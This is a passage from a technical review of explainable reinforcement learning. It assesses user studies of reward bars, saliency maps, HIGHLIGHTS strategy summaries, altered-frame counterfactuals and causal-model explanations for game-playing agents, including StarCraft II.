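| Bars against no bars | F(1, 122) = 6.454, p = .0123 | 0.46 | 75 |
| Saliency maps against no maps | F(1, 122) = 3.001, p = .0858 | 0.31 | 160 |

The published variances imply a gap of about 23 points between the group that saw both displays and the group that saw neither, with a standard deviation of about 31. The 23-point gap is nearly the value of one of the four main ideas.

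These calculations assume equal group sizes, roughly normal scores with equal variance, and independent participants. People in the same session saw the same display, so anything that affected a whole session would make the results less certain than the p values indicate. The riskiest assumption, made in the formula for n, is that the measured effect equals the true one. With about 30 people per group, the true d for both displays versus neither could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. At the low end, a new study would need nearly 400 people per group.

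Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both displays to do significantly better than the control group. The data don't rule out a benefit from either display alone. If bars alone truly raised scores by 0.46 standard deviations, an experiment with 31 people per group would fail to detect the effect more than half the time. If saliency maps alone raised them by 0.31, it would fail to detect the effect about three times in four.

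The experiment also doesn't show that bars work better than saliency maps, although only the result for bars is significant. With equal groups, the gap between the bars-only and maps-only groups is the difference between the two overall effects, about 0.15 standard deviations or 4 to 5 points. A study would need about 700 people per group to detect a gap that small reliably. The maps-only group also had the lowest share of experienced players, 68 per cent compared with 84 per cent in the control group. Anderson and colleagues considered experienced players evenly spread across the groups and made no adjustment, but in the control group experienced players tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.44, though only five people in that group were inexperienced).

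Much of the benefit of the bars may come from one of the four scored ideas, that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 62 people who saw bars, 36 wrote this, compared with 10 of the 62 who did not. Since the idea was worth 25 points, this difference alone would raise the average by about 10 points, out of a total advantage of roughly 14. The tutorial had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so people in the bar groups had already been told that the agent predicts its score and could easily infer that it tries to maximise it.

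### A fear of hitting friends

The bars exposed one thing that nobody could see by watching the game. The trained agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other option, yet its bars for damage to friends were often strongly negative, even for attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia" and treat it as a kind of bug. Eight participants noticed it, all of whom had seen bars. If bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the half who saw them is about 1 in 256. The result is somewhat less surprising because the researchers picked it from 18 kinds of remark they had counted. But 54 of the 62 people with bars did not mention the problem.

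The fear came from SARSA, the algorithm that trained the agent. For each reward type c, SARSA makes this correction after a move:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [ R_c(s, a) + γ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes in the next state. During training, an agent has to try some random actions to find out what they lead to. In this game, the share of random actions fell from 90 to 10 per cent, and some of these actions hit friends. SARSA includes these accidents in its predictions. After training, the agent stops acting at random, but its Q-values still allow for accidents that will no longer happen.

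The effect can be large. Suppose every future map has two friends and two enemies, one action in ten is random, and hitting a friend loses 100 points. Each future decision then adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 points. With γ = 0.9, the discounts 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on add up to 9. If the tank is predicted to survive indefinitely, its predicted loss from hitting friends is therefore 45 points, even when its current action is a perfectly safe attack on an enemy fort.

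An attack in which the tank dies avoids that predicted loss, so the agent can come to treat survival as a drawback. The participant who gave the best description had seen both displays and worked this out, writing that the agent gave a positive value to destroying itself because it weighed possible damage to its allies so heavily. The bars exaggerated the loss that would occur in the game, but they accurately showed the numbers the agent used to choose its moves.

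Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this fault by replacing a′ with the action that has the highest total Q-value over all the reward types. Each component then predicts the results of what the trained agent will do, without the random moves. They prove that the separate values become correct if the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Reducing the share of random actions under SARSA would not be enough, because the agent has to try the actions it usually rejects to get accurate bars for them. The fault isn't always serious, since SARSA's separate values were almost exactly right in the grid with gold and treasure.

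Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, for instance by attacking whichever target would suffer the most damage. Ten of the fifteen people who noticed this had seen saliency maps. This is weak evidence, since a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur by chance about one time in seven.

### Predictions that did not improve

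No group was clearly best at predicting the agent's moves. Each of the four, including the control group, beat the others at several of the 14 decisions, and nobody seemed to get better with practice. Four of the decisions were so easy that at least three-quarters of the control group got them right. At two others, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At one of these, everyone in the bars-only group was wrong.

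Reward bars were most useful when an enemy tank was on the map. Most people expected the agent to defend a friendly city from the tank, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, probably because none of its six reward types covered damage to enemy tanks. At all three decisions with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. Still, Anderson and colleagues report that only 19 people got the hardest of the three right, 13 of whom had seen bars.

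At three other decisions, people with both displays did worst and the control group did best. In one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the control group predicted this for that reason. A participant with both displays chose the wrong target, partly because they thought the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health). Yet this idea was one of those that earned points in the descriptions. The researchers had based the scoring on four principles that the agent's designers wanted it to follow, but the agent didn't always follow them. People could therefore score well for describing the agent as its designers intended and then mispredict what it did.

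In about a quarter of their predictions, people with bars tried to imagine the next set of bars and chose the target with the best ones. People with only saliency maps did something similar once in 14 decisions. The bars-only group referred to the current map less often than any other group, in an average of 9.1 of 14 explanations, compared with 11.6 in the control group. Imagining the bars can work only if the estimates are good, and it leaves less time to study the map.

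At every decision, the extra time that people with both saliency maps and reward bars took over the control group was more than the extra times of the maps-only and bars-only groups added together. People with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. People with bars, whether or not they also had maps, rated the task as more mentally demanding than people with maps alone did (an effect of about 0.54 standard deviations).

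Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra time came from having more saliency maps to look through. The maps-only group saw one row of maps, for the action the agent chose, while the group with both displays could look through four rows. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the second group's better descriptions or worse predictions came from combining maps with bars or from the additional maps. Anderson and colleagues also showed all 24 bars, rather than a shortened set like the one Erwig and colleagues had proposed, because they wanted the explanations to be complete.

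They also warn that eight minutes per decision and 14 decisions may not have been enough for people to learn from, and that the results may not carry over to games with more than four possible actions. In StarCraft II, an agent chooses among so many actions that someone would first have to decide which ones to show bars for.

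## Strategy summaries with saliency maps and with reward bars

Saliency maps and reward bars each explain one decision, so someone has to choose which decisions to show people. Anderson and colleagues chose them by hand for the tank game. For a strategy summary, software searches recordings of the agent and selects a few moments that show how it behaves overall. Two experiments by overlapping teams from the University of Augsburg and the Technion in Israel added explanations to such summaries. Saliency maps hardly helped people in the first experiment, but reward bars helped considerably in the second.

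### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's best and worst Q-value there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

On an empty road, a self-driving car loses little whichever action it takes, so the gap between its best and worst actions is small. When another car cuts in, the gap is large. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent many times and keeps the states with the largest gaps. It adds some of the moves before and after each one, because a single frame would mean little to a viewer.

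The most important states often look alike, and a summary has room for only a few. An extension, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore avoids near-duplicates. One version goes through the states from most to least important and skips any that are too similar to one it has already chosen. In an invented example, the soldier has met four states and the summary has room for two:

| State | Best Q-value | Second best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second best |
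|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a skeleton is about to reach a villager | 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| B: the same scene one move later | 8.5 | 2 | 1 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| C: skeletons close in, with two ways out | 4 | 3.8 | −2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| D: one skeleton, far from everybody | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS would choose A and B, which are almost the same clip. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would choose A, skip B and choose C.

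The last column uses the gap between the best and second-best actions instead of the best and worst, a change Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) made for Atari agents in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. Their Pac-Man agents had nine actions, some of which, such as "left" and "up-left", often have the same effect. The agents hardly ever tried some of the nine, so the worst Q-value could be arbitrarily low. In the example, the summary would now contain A and D. It would leave out C, because the two ways out are almost equally good, even though a wrong step there would be disastrous. The same could happen in Pac-Man whenever an agent has learned that "left" and "up-left" are equally good.

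Both formulas also depend on the agent's own estimates. If the soldier had never learned that skeletons are dangerous, its Q-values in state C would be nearly equal, and the summary would leave out the scene where that fault matters most.

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on 40 people and then on another 48, using three Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. Participants compared the agents in pairs and picked the better player. They did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with randomly chosen clips, and better still with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, mainly when the two agents were close in quality.

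### Pac-Man clips with saliency maps

Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. The regular agent earned the normal game points. The power pill agent earned points only for power pills, which turn the ghosts blue so that Pac-Man can eat them. The fear-ghosts agent earned the normal points but lost 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

The 133 participants, recruited online, watched five short clips of each agent. Half saw randomly chosen clips and half saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. About half of each group also saw a saliency map as a green overlay on the video. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, a short version for the 2022 IJCAI conference, reports the same experiment.

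The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it. If a unit has a share of 8 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 6 and 2. In most of the layers that process the image, the team's variant gives all 8 to the largest contributor, so the map highlights fewer areas. The maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, but they depended too little on the last layers and so hardly distinguished between actions.

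In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. They earned a point for each object connected to the agent's goal and for Pac-Man, since all three agents relied on its position. They lost half a point or a full point for other objects. In the second task, they saw two agents at a time and chose one to play for them. They earned a small bonus if they chose the one that scored more.

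| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Chosen clips | Chosen clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices between two agents | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction with the clips in the first task (out of 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Well-chosen clips helped people identify the important objects, both without maps (p = .008) and with them (p = .00003). They also helped people choose the better agent, although this result was significant only without maps (p = .014). People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent little more often than they would have by guessing.

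Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. With random clips, the maps may have made it harder to pick the right objects. The researchers tested only whether the maps helped (p = .965), but a test for harm would have given p of about .035. The most favourable results were for choosing between agents with random clips (p = .062) and for written descriptions with chosen clips, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = .088).

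The better descriptions came mainly from people who noticed that the agents used the area around Pac-Man. Noticing this earned a point for every agent, and the maps highlighted that area, so part of the gain may only show that people could read the maps. But many people seem not to have used the maps, since fewer than one in three written explanations from the groups with maps mentioned the green highlighting.

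In pilot studies, some participants also misread widely spread highlights as a sign that an agent was considering more information, when it had not learned what was important. Experience with AI may help. In the second task, the eight people with advanced AI experience who saw maps averaged more than two correct choices out of three, while the five who saw chosen clips without maps averaged 1.6. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that these groups are far too small to settle the question.

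### Reward bars on a highway and in Pac-Man

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues kept the four-group design but replaced the saliency maps with reward bars. They ran two studies with 164 participants each. After excluding people who failed an attention question or finished too quickly, they had 127 participants left in the first study and 159 in the second.

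In the first study, the agents drove a car on a highway with several lanes. Each of the four agents earned different rewards:

| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Keeping to the right-most lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The second study used three Pac-Man agents, which preferred normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts respectively. The four reward types were normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying. Participants saw eight scenes per agent in the highway environment and five in Pac-Man. The highway display showed reward bars for every available action, but the Pac-Man display showed them only for the agent's chosen action, because several of the nine actions overlap.

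For each pair of reward types, such as speed and the right-most lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

People who saw reward bars answered more questions correctly in both studies. On the highway, each group with bars outscored each group without them (p-values between .014 and .018). The same four comparisons in Pac-Man were all significant at p < .001. In Pac-Man, people without bars did better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones (p = .002), but HIGHLIGHTS clips made no significant difference on the highway. Septon and colleagues suspect that the highway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of scenes to matter much.

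Among people who saw reward bars, the way the software chose scenes made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues suggest that well-chosen scenes still helped when an agent's preferences were close together. One such agent, Fast and Furious, earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars were right about this agent 55 per cent of the time when they saw well-chosen scenes and 44 per cent when they saw random ones. But the margins of error overlap, and the researchers picked this example from several agents.

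The task was similarly hard with one Pac-Man agent, which preferred blue ghosts but had nearly equal Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills. Only about 30 per cent of people who saw chosen scenes recognised this preference, with or without bars. Among those who saw random scenes, 20 per cent recognised it with bars and 12 per cent without. All four groups did worse than chance, so most people had probably formed a wrong idea of this agent.

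Reward bars had little effect on how confident and satisfied people said they were. In the highway environment, ratings were about the same in all four groups. In Pac-Man, the group that saw random clips without bars gave somewhat lower ratings than the other three, but people who saw bars were no more satisfied than people who saw chosen clips without bars.

### Reasons for the different results

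Septon and colleagues offer several reasons why bars helped where saliency maps had not. Bars are explicit, whereas viewers have to interpret a saliency map. The agent learns the values the bars show and uses them to choose its actions, while saliency maps may not reflect how the agent decides, as the tests on Atari agents showed. The bars also appeared with still images, which are easier to study than a green patch moving across a video.

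These reasons are plausible, but the two experiments also addressed different questions. Septon and colleagues asked which rewards an agent preferred, and each bar stands for one of those rewards. They concede that bars may have been "too suited" to the task. In the earlier experiment, the maps of all three agents mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man, so they did little to distinguish agents with different goals. Maps might be more useful if the agents differed in the information they used, like the Breakout agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained with and without hint pixels.

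The Pac-Man answers were also somewhat circular. The game has many more normal pills than ghosts, so the reward sizes alone didn't show whether an agent preferred pills or ghosts. The researchers determined this by watching each agent's actions and Q-values over several full games. People with bars therefore saw some of the same kind of evidence that the researchers had used to set the correct answers. On the highway, where the correct answers followed the rewards in the table, bars still had a significant advantage, but the evidence for it was weaker.

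The result is also harder to interpret because the groups with bars saw still images, while the other groups watched videos. The still images left out the moves before and after each scene, which would normally make an agent harder to understand, so the bars probably account for most of the improvement. But neither experiment tested the same explanation with both images and video.

The bars may also be less faithful than claimed. Septon and colleagues write that they updated the Q-values for each reward type individually. Their agents therefore probably have the problem that Russell and Zimdars described, and the bars may include rewards that an agent could never collect together.

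These experiments did not randomly assign people between saliency maps and reward bars, and they used different agents, questions and scoring. The four-group tank experiment did randomize people between the two, but it did not settle which works better. A fairer test could use the same agents for both explanations, since an agent with separate Q-values for each reward can have saliency maps too. It could show both explanations on still images and ask what information the agent uses as well as what it prefers.

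### Altered frames in GANterfactual-RL

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, used much of the same design to test a third kind of explanation. They altered a game frame slightly so that the agent would choose a different action. In their example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and a viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has missed the path. In the altered frame, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man takes the path, which suggests it was avoiding the ghost.

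A neural network called the generator, G, makes these images. It learns from game frames labelled with the action the agent chose in each. A second network learns to distinguish real frames from generated ones and to guess the agent's action from a frame. The generator then tries to reduce a loss with three parts:

L = L_real + L_action + 10 L_back

L_real is lower when the second network takes the altered frame for a real one, and L_action is lower when that network guesses the intended action. For the third part, the generator changes a frame s from its original action a to a new action a′, and then back again:

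L_back = |s − G(G(s, a′), a)|

The bars stand for the sum of the differences between the pixels. This part discourages unnecessary changes, because the generator must be able to restore the original frame.

The generator therefore learns to satisfy the second network, which only imitates the agent. When the researchers gave the altered Pac-Man frames to the agents themselves, the agents chose the intended action 46 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for an older method by Olson and colleagues. This test was still artificial, because the agents received the same altered frame four times instead of the usual four successive frames, from which they can detect movement.

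In the user study, all participants saw five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states for each of three Pac-Man agents. One group saw only these states. The other two groups also had a slider that gradually turned each state into an altered frame, generated by the new method for one group and the older method for the other. Participants earned a point for each agent if they picked the one object it focused on and no others.

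| | No altered frames | Older method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants after exclusions | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Agents identified correctly (out of 3) | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The group using the new method did significantly better than the group with no altered frames (p = .001) and better than the group using the older method (p = .038). But one rule excluded people who had never looked at an altered frame, and it could apply only to the two groups that had such frames. The new method's group lost seven of its 30 participants, while the control group lost none. If careless participants were removed from one group but not the other, some of the gap comes from the exclusions. The older method's score is also surprisingly high, given that about three-quarters of its frames failed to produce the intended action. Perhaps people learned something just from seeing which objects changed.

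Knowing what an agent focused on didn't help people choose the right agent for a goal. Participants also had to say which of two agents would score more points and which would survive longer, and neither kind of altered frame improved their answers. Predicting the score required knowing both the game and the agent, and Huber, Demmler and colleagues think people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more. Their ghost-fearing agent, however, survived for about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the agent that hunted blue ghosts survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036 points.

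The altered frames did not make people more satisfied, and probably made them less so. In the first task, the test for higher satisfaction with the new method than without altered frames gave p = .996, so the opposite test would have given about .004. Some participants complained about errors in the images. People who rated the explanations poorly had still learned more from them, so satisfaction ratings would have been a bad substitute for the test of understanding.

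The paper also compares its result with the two earlier experiments, reporting that participants got 37 per cent of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50 per cent with its own altered frames and 60 per cent with reward bars. (A score of 1.65 out of 3 is actually 55 per cent.) These percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the explanations. Septon's participants could get a third of the answers right by guessing, while the people who saw saliency maps lost points for wrong objects. Comparing each explanation with the control group in its own study is safer. Participants who saw altered frames scored twice as high as the control group, whereas adding saliency maps to chosen clips barely raised scores.

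### Later work on summaries

Huber's (2024) dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brings the three experiments together. He concludes that built-in explanations outperformed post-hoc ones and that interactive images worked better than videos. Both conclusions fit the results, but they rest on comparisons between experiments that differed in several other ways.

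Other researchers have extended the summaries themselves. HIGHLIGHTS compares the Q-values of a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't suit a robot that can turn its wheels by any angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) instead measures how far two agents' behaviour diverges and selects clips that help people compare them.

Reward bars show what the agent expects from each alternative action, but not how it would behave after taking that action. For example, they might show a high speed reward for changing lanes, but not where the car would end up. To help people understand the agent's trade-offs, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, developed "contrastive highlights", which explain single decisions and were inspired by strategy summaries. Participants who saw these together with reward bars did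 significantly better than those who saw only one of the two.

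## Causal explanations of a StarCraft II agent

A causal model shows the steps by which an action leads to a reward, which reward bars leave out. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) built a causal model for an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and tested the model's explanations on 120 people.

### Equations with a direction

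A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that calculate each variable from its causes. The same four researchers use a coffee-delivery robot as an example in a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In a version with three variables, C is 1 if the robot has coffee, L is 1 if the robot is at the user's location, and U is 1 if the user has coffee. Each variable is otherwise 0.

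U = C × L

(The paper has a plus sign here, but its text says that the user gets coffee only if C and L are both 1.)

Suppose the robot has coffee and is in the right room, so U is 1. To find out what would have happened in the wrong room, we set L to 0 in the equation, which gives U = 0. Setting C to 0 does the same, so the coffee and the location are both causes of U. The equation works in one direction only. If the robot has no coffee and a colleague hands the user a cup, U becomes 1 but C stays 0. A correlation between C and U in the delivery records wouldn't show which affects the other.

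An action influence model adds the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues drew a graph of nine variables from a simplified StarCraft II match and labelled its arrows with the agent's four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack. Barracks produce marines, and supply depots limit how many units an army can have. Arrows labelled "train marines" therefore run from both kinds of building to the number of army units. Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it, such as

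army units = F(supply depots, barracks), if the action is "train marines"

The researchers chose the arrows in the causal model. The arrows end at two variables, the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed, which stand for the agent's rewards. Software fitted the equations to records of the agent's play during training, with each record updating only the equations for the action it contains. In a made-up example, the fitted equation army units = 3 × depots + 5 × barracks would predict 16 army units for two depots and two barracks.

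### From a question to a sentence

If someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the software starts at the variable that this action changes and follows the arrows to the rewards:

supply depots → army units → destroyed units and buildings

A larger graph could produce a very long chain, so the answer includes only the start of the chain, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards. Here, this leaves nothing out. The answer includes the rewards because psychologists have found that people explain actions mainly by the goals behind them.

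To answer "Why not build barracks?", the software compares two sets of values. The first describes the current state, which in the paper's example is one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units. The software then works out the values for which building barracks would be the best choice according to the model. This second set has three supply depots instead of one, and the other listed values are the same, so the software keeps only the difference in supply depots. A template turns that difference into the explanation that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

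The sentence leaves out the most useful part, that the agent has one supply depot and the model recommends three. The paper also doesn't make clear where the three comes from. Its formal definition recalculates only the variables that barracks affect, which don't include supply depots.

### Eight predictions by 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants online in the United States and assigned 30 to each of four groups. The first group saw only video of the agent. The second also received "relevant variable" explanations, an older kind that states which variable an action is likely to increase. The third received the causal explanations, and the fourth received a version of them that broke the actions down further.

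Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips from a match. Those in the groups with explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. The causal answers came with a drawing of the relevant part of the graph. Finally, participants watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned nothing. Four of the predictions involved a causal chain participants had already seen, and the other four required them to combine chains.

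| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the video-only group (p = .006) and the relevant-variable group (p = .034). The group given the detailed version did not differ significantly from any other group, and the relevant-variable group scored hardly higher than the video-only group (p = .930). The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the causal group's lead over the video-only group was about 0.87 standard deviations. The causal group averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8, and the video-only group 4.2. Participants did slightly worse when they had to combine chains.

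The tank experiment did not find this kind of result for reward bars or saliency maps. But the explanations may have helped partly by teaching people the game. Participants rated their StarCraft II experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average, and someone who learns that supply depots make room for a larger army can better predict the moves of any sensible player. A fifth group given a short lesson on the game's rules would have shown how much of the gain came from learning the game.

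Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows how much higher the causal group's average rating was:

| Rating | Compared with video only | Compared with relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = .061) | 0.87 (p = .012) |
| Sufficiently detailed | 0.75 (p = .039) | 1.01 (p = .002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = .082) | 0.74 (p = .029) |
| Helped me understand | 0.33 (p = .497) | 0.40 (p = .316) |

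People in the causal group predicted the agent better but did not feel that they understood it significantly better. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly from the other groups' on any of four measures. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent to trust it, or that this agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

### What an action makes possible later

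For the follow-up, the researchers collected 240 explanations that 30 people had written about the StarCraft agent. Many mentioned a future action, for example that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In the paper's example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water turns to ice, and the next day someone slips on it.

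A distal explanation adds the later action to the answer. A recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences, learns from the agent's play which future action depends most on the current one. The software includes this action only if it also lies on the causal chain. The answer might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer army units than is optimal, and that training them will enable it to attack.

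The researchers tested these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios. In one, the agent fought an enemy, and in another it rescued a missing unit. In the third, the participant and the agent had to put up a series of buildings together. Everyone took part in all three scenarios, with a different type of explanation in each, and made four choices per scenario. The table gives the share of correct choices:

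| Scenario | Video only | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50 per cent for causal explanations in the first scenario, but its test statistics match 53.)

Distal explanations beat video alone in all three scenarios, but they beat causal explanations significantly only when people built with the agent (p < .001). In that scenario, participants chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's, and an explanation of what the agent was preparing to do came close to telling them how to help. The researchers say the large gain needs further investigation. This shared task was also the only scenario in which participants rated distal explanations significantly higher than causal ones on all four measures.

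The study also tested the original causal explanations again, and they did less well. They were significantly better than video alone only in the fighting scenario (p = .019), and that test treats the four answers from each person as independent. A comparison of each person's total score gave p = .056. With 30 people per combination and only four questions, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the first study's result still needs a proper replication.

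### Learning the graph from play

Madumal and colleagues name the hand-drawn graph as a weakness in both papers, and REVEAL-IT raises the same problem for household tasks. Drawing nine variables and four actions is manageable, but the full version of StarCraft II has far too many actions to label by hand. The method also struggled in some simpler settings. The fitted equations predicted the agent's next action correctly 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft but only 57 per cent of the time for a two-legged walking robot, which can apply any amount of force to its joints instead of choosing from a list of actions.

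Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, replaced the hand-drawn graph with one that software learns from the agent's play. The software draws an arrow from one variable to another if the first helps predict the second even when the action and all other current variables are known. This condition is needed because many things in a game increase together. When the researchers left it out, the model produced explanations such as that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time. Another network estimates which arrows matter for each action, including continuous actions such as how hard to fire an engine. To explain an action, the software simulates several steps ahead and traces the paths from the action to the rewards.

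In an artificial environment with known causes, the method identified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent without the learned graph. The other tests used a moon-landing game, a pole-balancing task and a StarCraft II mini-game about producing marines. None of these experiments measured whether people understood the explanations.

The graph for the mini-game has no arrow from workers to money, though human players know that more workers bring in more income. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent had not tried building enough workers for the data to show the effect. A learned graph is thus limited to what the agent experienced, which could help an engineer but could mislead someone learning the game. People also still have to choose the variables, and the researchers reduced the mini-game's hundreds of variables to six before the software looked for causes.

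Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, also rely on experts to name the variables. They argue that people learn little from arrows tied to actions in games with many units. An arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" is obvious to anyone watching, since attacking is all those units can do. Their graph instead connects the numbers of units and buildings on each side. For every pair, software estimates how a change in one number affects the next change in the other while holding the rest constant. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign. This took half a second for 14 variables, compared with 7 and 21 seconds for two standard methods.

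The estimates are correct only if the list of variables includes everything that affects both variables in a pair. Unit counts don't record where the units are, so an arrow could reflect a difference in position. Some arrows also depend on how strict the threshold is. Tightening it removed eight arrows from the graph for MicroRTS, a small strategy game, including two that linked two of the agent's own unit types.

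Zhang and colleagues showed their graphs to eight experienced strategy game players. Each player predicted what would happen next in one MicroRTS position with a causal graph and in another without it. Without the graph, players could look back at earlier positions and see scores for how much each variable mattered. All eight answered correctly with the graph, and four did without it. If the graph made no difference, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that all four players who answered correctly only once did so with the graph. The researchers treat the result as exploratory. One of the published sample questions was which of the agent's units an increase in enemy "heavy" units would affect first, and the graph has arrows for exactly such effects. The players rated the graphs highly, though one did not understand why two unit types each seemed to reduce the other until the experimenter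 explained that they competed for the same resources.

### Several agents at once

A fixed graph is even harder to draw when several agents react to one another, as drivers do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a simulator instead. If a passenger asks why a self-driving car changed lanes, the paper's system, CEMA, goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed. To find the car's purpose, CEMA compares the runs with and without the lane change. If the trip takes an average of 20 seconds with it and 26 without (invented numbers), the explanation is that changing lanes saves time. To find what prompted the lane change, CEMA looks for behaviour by other cars that correlates with it across the runs, such as the car ahead slowing down.

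The researchers tested CEMA in four driving scenarios and then in versions with more traffic, including one with 20 vehicles. Its answers agreed with those of experts. But the car chose its route with a planning program that searches through possible manoeuvres, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a network trained by reinforcement learning.

In the first survey, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour. In the second, 200 people rated a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. They rated CEMA's at least as highly, and trust in self-driving cars was 0.11 points higher among those who had already read the mixture (p < .05). The surveys measured whether people liked and trusted the explanations, not whether they could predict what the car would do.

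*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used prediction questions, in scenarios such as a search and rescue with four agents and four tasks. Its explanations describe how the tasks depend on one another and do not use a causal model. Participants rated them higher than a baseline that describes each agent separately. The paper argues that the baseline was less effective because readers had to work out for themselves how the agents' tasks were connected.

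### Causes in the game and causes in the network

A causal model can describe a game correctly but provide little information about the agent's network. Suppose a StarCraft agent has learned to build a supply depot whenever the clock reaches three minutes. Madumal's graph would still explain the move by the larger army that the depot allows. The depot does allow a larger army, but the agent built it because of the clock. The explanation would be much the same if the agent had picked the action at random, because every action in the graph eventually leads to a reward.

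In the follow-up paper, the researchers concede that the equations show why an action would be a good idea, but not why the agent chose it. They therefore trained a small decision tree to imitate the agent, and the distal explanations mention only variables that appear both in the tree and on the causal chain. The tree predicted 97 per cent of the agent's actions in StarCraft, 73 per cent in the moon-landing game and 68 per cent for the walking robot. Even a tree that matched every action might base its predictions on different information from the agent's. In Pong, for example, a tree that uses the ball's position could imitate an agent that uses the position of the opponent's paddle, and the difference would appear only when somebody hid the paddle.

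Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs describe the policy's behaviour and don't recover the computations inside the network. Yu and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful when the agent has trained on games simulated from the same causal model. Such training ties the agent's experience to the model, but the policy is still a separate network that may have learned to respond to the clock. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) takes a more direct approach and builds a causal model of the computation that produces the policy. Such a model is easier to build when that computation is an explicit planning procedure than when it is the training of a large network.

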